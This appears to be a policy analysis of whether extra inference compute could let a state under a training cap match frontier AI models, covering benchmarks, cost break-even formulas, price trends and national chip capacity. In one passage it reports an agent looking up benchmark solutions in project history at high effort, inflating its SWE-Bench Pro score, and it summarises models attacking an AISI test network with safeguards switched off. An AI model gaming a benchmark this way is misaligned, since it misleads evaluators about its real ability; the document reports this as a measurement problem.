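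The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The result is still a large advance since April, when Mythos Preview first completed the earlier, much weaker network.

It is unclear whether Sol had the same token budget as the Astra models. If its budget was smaller, less inference may explain part of the difference. If the budgets were equal, Sol's failures show only what it could not do at that budget, and it might have succeeded with ten times more. The two Astra models also differ in efficiency. GPT-6.2 Astra had a median of 15.4 hours and $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

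A separate comparison makes it less likely that the result depended on one network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on security tasks involving real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra at the easiest of four levels, and from 17% to 39% at the third. Neither model solved any tasks at the hardest level. Security tasks have clear tests of success, which should make them well suited to inference, yet changing the model still made a large difference.

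### Higher effort settings

Developers now let users choose how much a model reasons, with settings such as low, medium and high. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) compares these settings for eight models on mathematics, science, command-line and software tasks. The models usually solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five new tasks when raised one setting above high but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

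Much of this could be luck, because each model tried each agent task only once per setting. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at both settings, it will succeed at the lower and fail at the higher 16% of the time. Sun and colleagues checked this with four runs per task on another benchmark, and found reversals about as often as chance would produce them. Their results therefore show that a single run at the highest setting can fail tasks that a run at a lower setting would solve, but not that longer reasoning makes a model worse at particular tasks.

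Some of the gains from higher effort on SWE-Bench Pro came from looking up the answers. The benchmark's original files included each project's history, which contained the correct solution. Sol looked up that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at the highest effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A larger budget gives an agent more opportunity both to work out an answer and to find an existing one. Finding an existing answer may be useful in ordinary work, but it makes the benchmark a poor guide to performance on new problems.

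Sun and colleagues also tested a simple rule, in which the model starts at its lowest effort and tries again at its highest only if an outside check rejects the first answer. This matched or beat always using the highest effort for every model and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6%. The rule has an advantage because, unlike the constant setting, it includes a check on the first answer and a second attempt. A state could use the rule to save its chips for the hard cases, but only if it had a reliable check to show when to try again.

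### Missing knowledge

Reasoning can connect facts a model has learned, but it can't produce facts missing from the model's training. This probably explains part of the HealthBench result, where all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues caution that their software or the automatic grader could also be responsible.

Models did improve with larger budgets on Humanity's Last Exam, which also demands a lot of specialist knowledge, but much of that improvement depended on feedback. Resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each one was correct, but 9.3 points when it did not. With feedback, a model can work through the plausible answers until one is accepted, and most of the gain took 12 or 13 submissions. A state can't supply such feedback on a question whose answer it doesn't already know.

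Even the 9.3 points are somewhat inflated, because McFadyen and colleagues credited an attempt if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks. When a model lacks facts, searching for them, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did, works better than reasoning for longer, provided that someone has published the facts and the model can judge which sources to trust.

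### Visual perception

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. It includes only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The questions come in groups of four variants. Under the strictest score, a model passes a group only if it answers each variant correctly four times, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

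Perceptual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. A model that misreads a picture bases all its later reasoning on the mistake. An agent that could enlarge or measure parts of an image might do better, but Kelly and colleagues allowed no tools.

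More reasoning about images can still help a model that reads them well enough. *CaveBench* (2026) tested physical reasoning from pictures with six-step questions. Higher effort raised the share of questions that OpenAI's Sol answered entirely correctly from 59.5% to 74.0%, but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. The weaker model's decline is discouraging for a state that hopes to make up for poor vision with more inference.

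Time is another limit when the situation keeps changing during a task. *LOLPlay* (2026) tested models on 36 set tasks in a fast computer game. GPT-6 Astra completed nine at low effort and six at high effort, and neither of the other two models did better at high effort. The differences are small, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of slower responses. Still, such tasks leave little time to use a large inference budget, however many chips are available.

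### Consistency across repeated tries

The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. In 16 tries, they solved every group at least once, but they got all 16 right for only 85.8% of groups on average. This last figure matters more for unsupervised automated work.

Longer reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's strict score from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at maximum effort. Repeated attempts with voting can also remove occasional errors, but not errors the model makes every time. Kelly and colleagues found that, averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six runs.

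In the same data, four attempts would have closed less than half of the gap between a weak model and a better one, even with a perfect way to choose among the four answers. GPT-6 Luna, one of the weakest models tested, answered 74.8% of questions correctly with one attempt and would have reached 85.4% with four. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 97.8% with one attempt. Four attempts would have raised Astra's score by only 0.1 points, because it nearly always failed on the same few questions.

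### Judgment in open-ended research

Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

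In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is the most serious failing for inference scaling. A state could have a model write a hundred research plans, but if the model can't identify the best one, human experts would have to read them all to choose.

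Epoch AI did not test whether a much larger budget would have raised these scores, so the limit could be less firm than it appears. More tokens could well help with parts of the work, such as checking calculations or gathering sources, and two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor. But the results give no reason to expect an older model to match Fable 5.2 by reasoning longer. Even GPT-6.2 Astra, whose benchmark record is about as good as Fable's, did not match it here.

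### Exact checks and the mathematical proofs of 2026

Mathematics is the strongest case for heavy inference, because a proof checker largely removes the verifier errors that limit repeated sampling elsewhere. The checker can also verify partial results. If a proof depends on twenty smaller claims, a system can try to prove each one separately and keep the proofs that pass.

The results of 2026 show how far this can go. Kelly and colleagues mention recent advances including formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean. That hypothesis extends an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

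These results are direct evidence of what a state's permitted clusters could do if it has such a model when an agreement takes effect. The state could keep attempting open problems for years without another training run. It could do the same with practical work that people can state formally, such as proving that software meets its specification. Someone would still have to make sure that the formal statement means what was intended, because the checker verifies only the proof.

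These results are much less direct evidence for a state that has only a weaker model, because frontier models produced them. OpenAI credits "big bets" in pretraining as well as in reinforcement learning for GPT-6 Astra. To learn how far inference could substitute for that training, researchers would have to give an older model the same problems and proof checker, with far more computation. They would also need to count the failed attempts, since a list of solved problems leaves out the computation spent on the unsolved ones.

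The closest comparison is AISI's work on FrontierMath, and it is not encouraging for a capped state. Extra tokens helped more on FrontierMath than on any other benchmark in the table, but the oldest models levelled off first. Model generations also differed in which problems they could solve, more than on the other benchmarks. Similarly, in the gpt-oss comparison on scientific programming, the larger model gained more from extra tokens. Even with an exact checker, a model must first find a correct proof, and on the hardest problems its chance of doing so seems to depend heavily on training.

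A weaker model could improve its chances on hard problems by using others' published results. Once a frontier model's proof is public, any state can check it and give its intermediate claims to its own model as a starting point. This would help with problems close to the published work, but would do little for problems that a rival had solved in secret or that nobody had attempted.

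## What does the extra inference cost per task, set against a training run?

When extra inference lets a weaker model match a stronger one, the added cost recurs with every task, whereas a developer pays for a training run once and can spread that cost over all the model's tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) takes up this contrast from Ord and adds that the price of a given level of performance has been falling fast. Which route is cheaper therefore depends on how many tasks a state has and how long the extra cost lasts.

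### The break-even volume

Suppose a state may choose freely between two ways of doing the same work to the same standard. It can pay F for a larger training run, after which each task costs b. Or it can keep its smaller model and pay s per task, which includes the extra inference. After V tasks the first route has cost F + bV and the second has cost sV. The two are equal when

V = F / (s − b)

V is the break-even number of tasks, and s − b is the premium the state pays per task for using the smaller model. The larger training run is cheaper than extra inference only if the state runs more than V tasks. If the premium is zero or negative, the larger run never recovers its cost.

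The formula leaves out the cost of the smaller model, which is zero if the state downloads one and small if it trains one under the MIRI draft's cap.

### What a frontier run costs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert training compute into dollars by dividing the total FLOP by the FLOP a chip achieves in an hour, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by the hourly rental price. For two Chinese developers, they assume Nvidia H800 chips that have a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, run at 15–35% of that peak during pretraining, and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

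Grok 4's training, estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take about 560 million chip-hours and cost about $1.3 billion at the middle of those ranges, with extremes of $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. Reinforcement learning would raise the figure because it uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, but xAI's chips would lower it because they have faster connections than the H800. A run at the 10^24 FLOP cap costs about $2.5 million on the same assumptions.

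Estimates based on the cost of owning chips are lower because they exclude the cloud provider's profit. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's figures for hardware and energy up to July 2026. The most expensive run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as expecting developers to come close to that in 2024. A billion dollars is a fair round number for F. That is only about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

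The final training run accounts for a minority of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including some $500 million on the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The final runs' share was 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. If a larger model required $10 billion of research in total, the break-even volume would be ten times higher. That figure is somewhat too high, because much of the research would also improve a smaller model, and a developer behind the frontier can copy what has worked for others.

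### Break-even at a dollar and at a thousand dollars

If F is $1 billion, the break-even volume is a billion tasks at a premium of $1 per task and a million tasks at a premium of $1,000.

Suppose each task costs 100 times as much on the state's model as on the frontier model. The premium is then 99 times the frontier model's cost. This ratio assumes the most favourable exchange rate in Ord's range and a state that starts from gpt-oss-120b with a hundredfold gap in training.

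| Task | Cost with the stronger model | Premium at 100 times the cost | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD-level science question | $0.0004 | $0.04 | 25 billion |
| Task costing one cent | $0.01 | About $1 | 1 billion |
| Task costing ten dollars | $10 | About $1,000 | 1 million |
| Attack on AISI's hardest network | $168 | About $16,600 | 60,000 |

The price in the first row comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which estimated the cost per question of OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna when it answers 75% of GPQA Diamond correctly. The last row is the median for GPT-6.2 Astra. It shows how quickly the extra inference cost could build up on long agent runs, but extra inference may not replace pretraining there at all, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on that network every time.

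GPT-6 Astra also broke into the same network, at a median cost of $429 per run, $261 more than GPT-6.2 Astra. If the newer model had required a separate billion-dollar training run, the savings would have covered its cost only after 3.8 million attacks, probably more than any state would carry out. OpenAI's update may well have cost far less, in which case the break-even number of attacks would be proportionally lower.

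Costs can rise steeply with the length of a task, as Ord's figures for older agents show. He priced agents by the hour of human work they replaced. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours. That is roughly $10 and $240 per task, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks that take an hour and a half, or about $525 per task. It failed half of them, so each success cost more than $1,000 if failures cost as much as successes.

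These are all estimates of what a customer would pay. A state with its own data centres would avoid paying the developer's margin, but would have to buy the chips and the electricity.

### Huawei's bound

Amer and colleagues, whose method stops training early and makes up the difference with extra attempts, derive a break-even volume in tokens instead of dollars. Their bound is

N_infer ≤ 6(1 − r) / (λ − 1) × N_train

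N_train is the number of tokens in the full training run, and r is the share of that run's compute that the developer still uses. If training stops after 40% of the run, r is 0.4. The multiplier λ (lambda) is the compute needed to serve the early version with extra attempts, divided by the compute needed to serve the finished model without them. N_infer is the most inference the developer can serve before the early version has used more total compute, including training, than the finished model would have.

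One row of their table is for a full run of 3 trillion tokens, with r = 0.4 and λ = 8. The bound is (6 × 0.6 / 7) × 3 trillion, or 1.54 trillion tokens, which is about 1.5 billion answers at 1,024 tokens each.

Amer and colleagues get the 6 by assuming that a training token takes six times as much compute as an inference token. The usual estimates are 6N FLOP per training token and 2N per inference token, which give a ratio of 3, and Epoch AI also uses that ratio. Amer and colleagues attribute their higher figure to the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight updates. But the two passes already make up the factor of 3, and the weights are updated only once per large batch, so the updates add little compute per token. Using 3 instead of 6 halves the bound to 0.77 trillion tokens, or about 750 million answers.

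Amer and colleagues' definition of N_infer also double-counts the extra attempts, because it includes their tokens when λ already accounts for them. The formula balances only if N_infer counts the tokens that the finished model would have needed for the same work. In the example, the early version would generate up to eight times as many.

The bound applies to a training cap if r and λ both measure compute. A state with a hundredth of a rival's training compute has r = 0.01. If it needs 100 times as much inference compute per task, λ is 100, and the corrected bound is 3 × 0.99 / 99, or 3% of N_train. For a rival model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is 300 billion tokens generated by the rival's service. OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day when Epoch AI wrote its analysis, so a service of that size would reach the break-even point in three days.

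### Splitting compute between training and inference

The best size for a training run depends on how much the model will be used, so developers who can choose freely should end up spending similar amounts of compute on training and inference. In Epoch AI's example, a developer spends 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 FLOP) on training and 100 on inference. If ten times more training compute lets it get the same results with a tenth of the inference compute, it can spend 10 on each, for a total of 20 zettaFLOP instead of 101. A developer that starts with 100 on training and 1 on inference saves just as much by shifting compute to inference.

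The best split between training and inference compute is uneven when the exchange rate between them is uneven. Suppose β orders of magnitude of training compute replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute, and the developer wants the smallest total of training compute T and inference compute I that gives the same performance. At that minimum, a slight cut in one requires an equal increase in the other, so αI = βT. Training's share of the total is then α/(α + β).

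Epoch AI gives an example in which ten times more training compute cuts the inference needed by a factor of 100. The exponent α, the orders of magnitude of inference saved per order of magnitude of added training, is then 2. If 300 zettaFLOP is split equally, a small shift towards training cuts the total to 283 without loss of performance. If the split is already 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same shift raises the total to 315. At Ruiloba Portilla's headline rate, where α is 1.4, the most efficient split would give training 58% of the compute. That split would give one side more than ten times as much compute as the other only if α were below 0.1 or above 10, far outside anything researchers have measured.

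The argument assumes that the developer can still trade training compute against inference compute near its current levels of each, and that it can predict demand. The argument fits the one comparison Epoch AI makes. OpenAI's 100 billion tokens a day came to about 36 trillion a year. Inference took a third as much compute per token as training, so the year's total was similar to the compute for training on 10 trillion tokens.

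A training cap prevents a state from reaching this balance. Suppose the best plan for some work uses 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^26 for inference. If the state may train with only 10^24 FLOP, it needs a hundred times more inference, or 10^28 FLOP, even at the one-for-one rate. The same work then takes about 50 times as much compute in total.

### Why each further gain costs more

The table shows the dollar cost of logarithmic returns for a hypothetical model that solves half of its tasks at $1 per task and gains 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. AISI measured a similar gain, 12 points, on FrontierMath.

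| Spending per task | Share of tasks solved | Cost of each additional task solved |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | |
| $10 | 60% | $90 |
| $100 | 70% | $900 |
| $1,000 | 80% | $9,000 |

At $1,000 per task, the average cost of a solved task is $1,250, but the last tenth of the tasks cost $9,000 each to solve, so a budget based on the average would understate the cost of solving them. On a benchmark like SWE-Bench Pro, where using ten times as many tokens added about 1 point, each additional success would cost ten times as much as one of those tasks.

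The premium for using the smaller model instead of a larger one grows in the same way, so the larger training run breaks even after fewer tasks when the work must be more reliable. If a larger run raised the success rate by 10 points at every level of inference spending, the larger model would solve 70% of tasks at $10 per task, while the smaller one would need $100. At that $90 premium, a billion-dollar run breaks even after about 11 million tasks. For a success rate of 80%, the premium is $900 and the run breaks even after about 1.1 million.

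Commercial prices show a similar pattern across models. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) reports that mid-tier models deliver 90% of flagship capability at one-sixth of the cost. A state could lower its average premium by using heavy inference only when a reliable check shows that an ordinary attempt has failed. If one task in a hundred needs an extra $1,000 and the rest need nothing extra, the average premium is $10 per task and the break-even volume rises from 1 million tasks to 100 million.

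### How fast prices fall

The extra inference cost would matter less if it fell quickly. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The annual fall was 16- to 19-fold in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles.

The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye's best-known example comes from this early period. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, Luna could do so for $0.0004, a fall of about 80-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

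Ruiloba Portilla estimated a faster fall, of 73-fold a year. He tracked the cost of running Artificial Analysis's whole Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, on the cheapest model above each of several scores. The 73 is the median rate across these series. When he gave more weight to the rates he could estimate more precisely, the result was 32,000-fold, because the very expensive o1 dominated one series. Without that series it was 27-fold. The estimate is only a rough guide to how fast costs are falling, since one model can change it this much.

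Several other estimates measure different things again:

| Source | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, same models | Posted price per token of models already on sale | 7% |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | Posted price per token at equal capability | 40% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given level of benchmark performance | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13-fold |
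| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a given level of capability | About 30-fold |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Cheapest run of a whole index above a given score | 73-fold |

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) gives the lowest figures. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Zhu averages over models of every quality, whereas Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest model that reaches a given score. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model sees prices fall much faster than they do across the whole market. Zhu's main index also measures the price per token, so it misses the savings when a newer model solves the same problem with fewer tokens. In Epoch AI's example from FrontierMath, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million to reach that score in December 2025. GPT-5.2's tokens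 cost more, so the bill fell only about threefold.

Zhu also calculated prices per completed task and could not establish any decline. This is weak evidence against the faster estimates, because the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered few of the cheapest models. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, which also used Artificial Analysis's measured costs, found a decline of about 30-fold a year.

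*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that running the leading models was becoming 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even while a fixed level of performance became cheaper. The rates above don't describe the cost of staying at the frontier, so a state trying to do that has to account for both trends.

### How much of the fall would continue under a cap

Most of the fall seems to come from new models. In Zhu's data, the average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly between January 2025 and July 2026, so the whole quality-adjusted decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. Half of the decline happened in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, although the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a modest decline.

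For a state with a fixed base model, Zhu's 7% is closer to the relevant figure than 13-fold. A $1,000 premium would fall to $6 after two years if it shrank 13-fold a year, but only to about $870 if it shrank 7% a year.

The true figure is probably higher than 7%. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* notes that developers of closed models tend not to change the prices of older models, so list prices may stay the same while costs fall. It also found that prices of open-licence models fell considerably more slowly than prices overall. Any company can host an open model, so competition may already keep its price near cost, and part of the faster fall in closed-model prices could come from developers accepting lower profits. A state that runs its own model cannot gain from those lower profits.

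Epoch AI lists several technical causes of the fall, and a cap would affect them differently. Better serving software makes an unchanged model cheaper to run, for example by guessing several tokens ahead and having the model check them together. Newer chips do too, to the extent that the MIRI draft would let a state have them. Other savings come from training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, and from training models to reason more briefly. Some of this training would fit within the draft's limits, at least if it used techniques on the draft's whitelist, but the small models would no longer have a succession of larger and better ones to imitate.

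Epoch AI thinks the fall might slow even without a cap. A model below some size probably cannot work well as a general agent, however good its teacher model is. Models trained by imitation also tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

### What changes when an agreement forbids the larger run

A developer that is free to choose pays for the larger training run once it expects to pass the break-even volume. After that, it no longer pays the extra inference cost per task. A state under a cap can't make that run, so it keeps paying the extra cost for as long as it complies, even after it passes the break-even volume.

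Across many tasks, this premium can add up to far more than the cost of a training run. A state that pays an extra $1 on each of 2 billion tasks a year spends $1 billion every six months, so after ten years it has spent $20 billion to avoid a $1 billion run. The gap is smaller in an open market, where a frontier model has to earn back its cost quickly, before a better one replaces it. If an agreement freezes the frontier, a larger model would stay ahead for as long as the agreement lasts. The financial reward for breaking the cap, or for leaving the agreement, therefore grows with the number of years the state expects the cap to last.

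More chips would not remove the capped state's disadvantage. Epoch AI describes an AI system's output as proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute, and c is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that replace one order of magnitude of training. If c is 1, a developer that doubles both training and inference gets four times the output, while a capped state that can double only its inference gets twice the output. This applies only within the range where inference can substitute for training.

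Extra inference costs far less than the forbidden training run when a state has only a small number of valuable tasks. A state that pays an extra $1,000 on each of 10,000 research or security problems a year spends $10 million, and would take a century to spend as much as the run costs. The cap is cheap for that state to obey, provided its model can solve the problems at all. A training cap therefore costs the most for ordinary services with billions of requests, and very little for a weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency with a short list of hard problems.

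## How many such tasks could a national fleet run, and which states have one?

The number of AI chips a state can use sets how many of these tasks it can do in a day.

### From chips to tasks

A fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, would do 3 × 10^19 FLOP per second if its servers achieved 30% of that peak. A model with 40 billion active parameters takes 8 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so the fleet would process about 375 million tokens per second, or 3.2 × 10^13 a day.

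The largest budget in AISI's short security exercises was 50 million tokens. At that budget, the fleet could run about 650,000 tasks a day. If a weaker model needed a thousand times as many tokens per task, the fleet could run about 650 a day.

A smaller base model recovers part of this loss. If gpt-oss-120b needs 210 times as many tokens as a frontier rival, the fleet could use it to run about 24,000 of these tasks a day. That is fewer than with the 40-billion-parameter model by a factor of 27 rather than 210, because gpt-oss-120b has only 5.1 billion active parameters.

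### Memory and long contexts

The 30% figure is an assumption. Chips have to fetch data from memory as well as calculate, and fetching often takes longer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, from May 2026, examines this for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips.

The model's weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the chips must read them from memory each time the model produces a token. One reading takes about 0.9 milliseconds at the rack's full memory speed. A rack serving a single user would spend nearly all its time fetching weights, so operators serve many users together. One reading then produces a token for each user, even when there are hundreds.

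The chips must also read the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text so far and saves the model from processing that text again. Each user has a separate cache that grows with the length of the text. For 870 users with about 8,500 tokens each, the caches take up about 240 gigabytes, half the size of the weights. With 128,000 tokens each, they would take up about 3.7 terabytes, seven times the size of the weights. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, long conversations strain the chips' fast memory and force operators to move some of this data to slower storage.

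Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to match 111 measured runs. The chips achieved about 65% of their peak computing speed but 30% of their peak memory speed. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a rack produces about 400,000 output tokens per second. The 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion per second. With 128,000 tokens of input per request, that total falls to 500 million.

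Each of these chips counts as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the example fleet would contain about 40,000 of them. The table applies Epoch AI's figures to that fleet.

| Assumption | Output tokens per second | Tasks of 50 million tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of peak speed, no memory limits | 375 million | 650,000 |
| Short requests, model writes all 50 million tokens | 235 million | 400,000 |
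| Long requests, model writes all 50 million tokens | 6 million | 10,000 |
| Long requests, model reads 128 tokens for each one it writes | 6 million | 1.3 million |

The last two rows differ so much because an agent's token budget includes the earlier text it rereads. The simple estimate is about right for an agent that mostly rereads, but could be more than 60 times too high for one that mostly writes. The 10,000 figure is pessimistic because Epoch AI's rate for long requests includes the work of reading 128 tokens for every one written. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) likewise finds that agents vary widely in how much memory they need relative to computation, so no single throughput figure applies to all of them.

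### Why more chips do not speed up a single chain

Because the model writes a chain in order, the time a chain takes depends on how fast a single user receives tokens, not on the size of the fleet. Epoch AI assumes that each user receives at least 35 tokens per second. An operator can raise this speed by serving fewer users on each rack, but the rack then produces fewer tokens in total. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* describes the same tradeoff between speed for one user and output per chip.

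The operator can also gain only so much this way. Epoch AI's fit to the measured runs includes a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step, partly from communication between chips. Even if everything else took no time, a model that produced one token per step could not exceed 200 tokens per second. Guessing several tokens ahead roughly triples the speed, which would raise the limit to around 600.

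| New tokens in one chain | At 35 per second | At 200 per second | At 600 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 hours | 83 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 50 million | 17 days | 3 days | 23 hours |
| 1 billion | 11 months | 58 days | 19 days |
| 50 billion | 45 years | 8 years | 2.6 years |

Chips designed for fast output to a single user can beat these speeds, and better software could shorten the delay, but neither would make the last row practical. A task that needs 50 billion tokens, a thousand times more than 50 million, is therefore feasible only if most of the work can run in parallel. If even a tenth of those tokens had to be generated one after another, the task would take about 290 days at 200 tokens per second, however many chips the state had.

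Ord also points out that longer reasoning chains slow the work. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has estimated that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. A system that needs chains a hundred times longer to reach the same level of ability would work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed. A state using such a system might solve the same problem as its rival, but months later. That delay would matter a great deal in a cyber conflict and much less in designing a new material.

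### Fewer copies at once

At Epoch AI's minimum speed of 35 tokens per second, the example fleet could serve about 6.7 million short requests at once, or 170,000 long ones. If each task took a thousand parallel attempts, the fleet could work on only 6,700 short tasks or 170 long ones at a time.

Ord treats the number of copies that can run at once as a measure of how strongly a new model affects the world on release. Amodei expected the chips used to train a frontier model to be able to run millions of copies of it afterwards. If each copy needs a hundred times more inference to perform at the same level, those chips can run only tens of thousands. The fleet then does a hundredth as much work each day, whether it runs fewer copies or slower ones.

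The operator could instead use far more inference on some tasks than on others. In his Forethought essay, Ord imagined someone using 100,000 times the normal inference on a small number of important tasks. Doing this for a task that normally takes 50 million tokens would occupy the whole example fleet for less than four hours, provided the work could run in parallel. Ord also noted that inference is much easier than training to split across sites, so a state's fleet could include many medium-sized data centres.

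### Capacity by country

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. The best recent estimates of its location use customs records and domestic chip production data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, as 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China had about 18% of the chips by number, but many were less powerful models.

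An older count, by Epoch AI, covers only large clusters. It found that as of May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of their total performance and China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the same data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) gives the European Union less than 5% and all remaining countries together about 5%. The Gulf states are in that last group, so their combined share was at most a few per cent.

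The table applies these shares to 20 million H100-equivalents and uses the simple rate of 6.5 tasks per chip per day. The shares come from different counts and do not add up to 100%.

| Location | Share of AI compute | H100-equivalents | Tasks per day at 50 million tokens | Tasks per day at 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72–75% | About 15 million | 97 million | 97,000 |
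| China | About 10% | About 2 million | 13 million | 13,000 |
| European Union | Under 5% | Under 1 million | Under 6.5 million | Under 6,500 |
| All others, including the Gulf | About 5% | About 1 million | 6.5 million | 6,500 |

If each fleet did nothing else, the United States could run one 50-million-token task per inhabitant every three or four days, and China could do so about every three and a half months.

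China's position is also less secure than it looks from its share. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. Domestic production is still small. Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the figure could be around 1% by 2028 if China can't buy foreign memory. A memory shortage would especially hurt long agent runs.

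The Chinese government plans to change this. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that the industry ministry is aiming for 9,800 exaFLOPS by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. If the ministry counts at the precision used for the H100 figure above, the target equals nearly 10 million H100-equivalents, or about half the world's total in May 2026. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a single site in Inner Mongolia.

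Capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, as Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) counts memory and communication between chips as well as computing power, and newer designs have improved both. Two states with equal totals in H100-equivalents may therefore have quite unequal inference capacity if one has newer chips. For the same reason, the MIRI draft's limit on chip production might not freeze inference capacity entirely, since a state that replaced old chips with newer designs could run more agents with the same nominal computing power.

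### Foreign-owned chips

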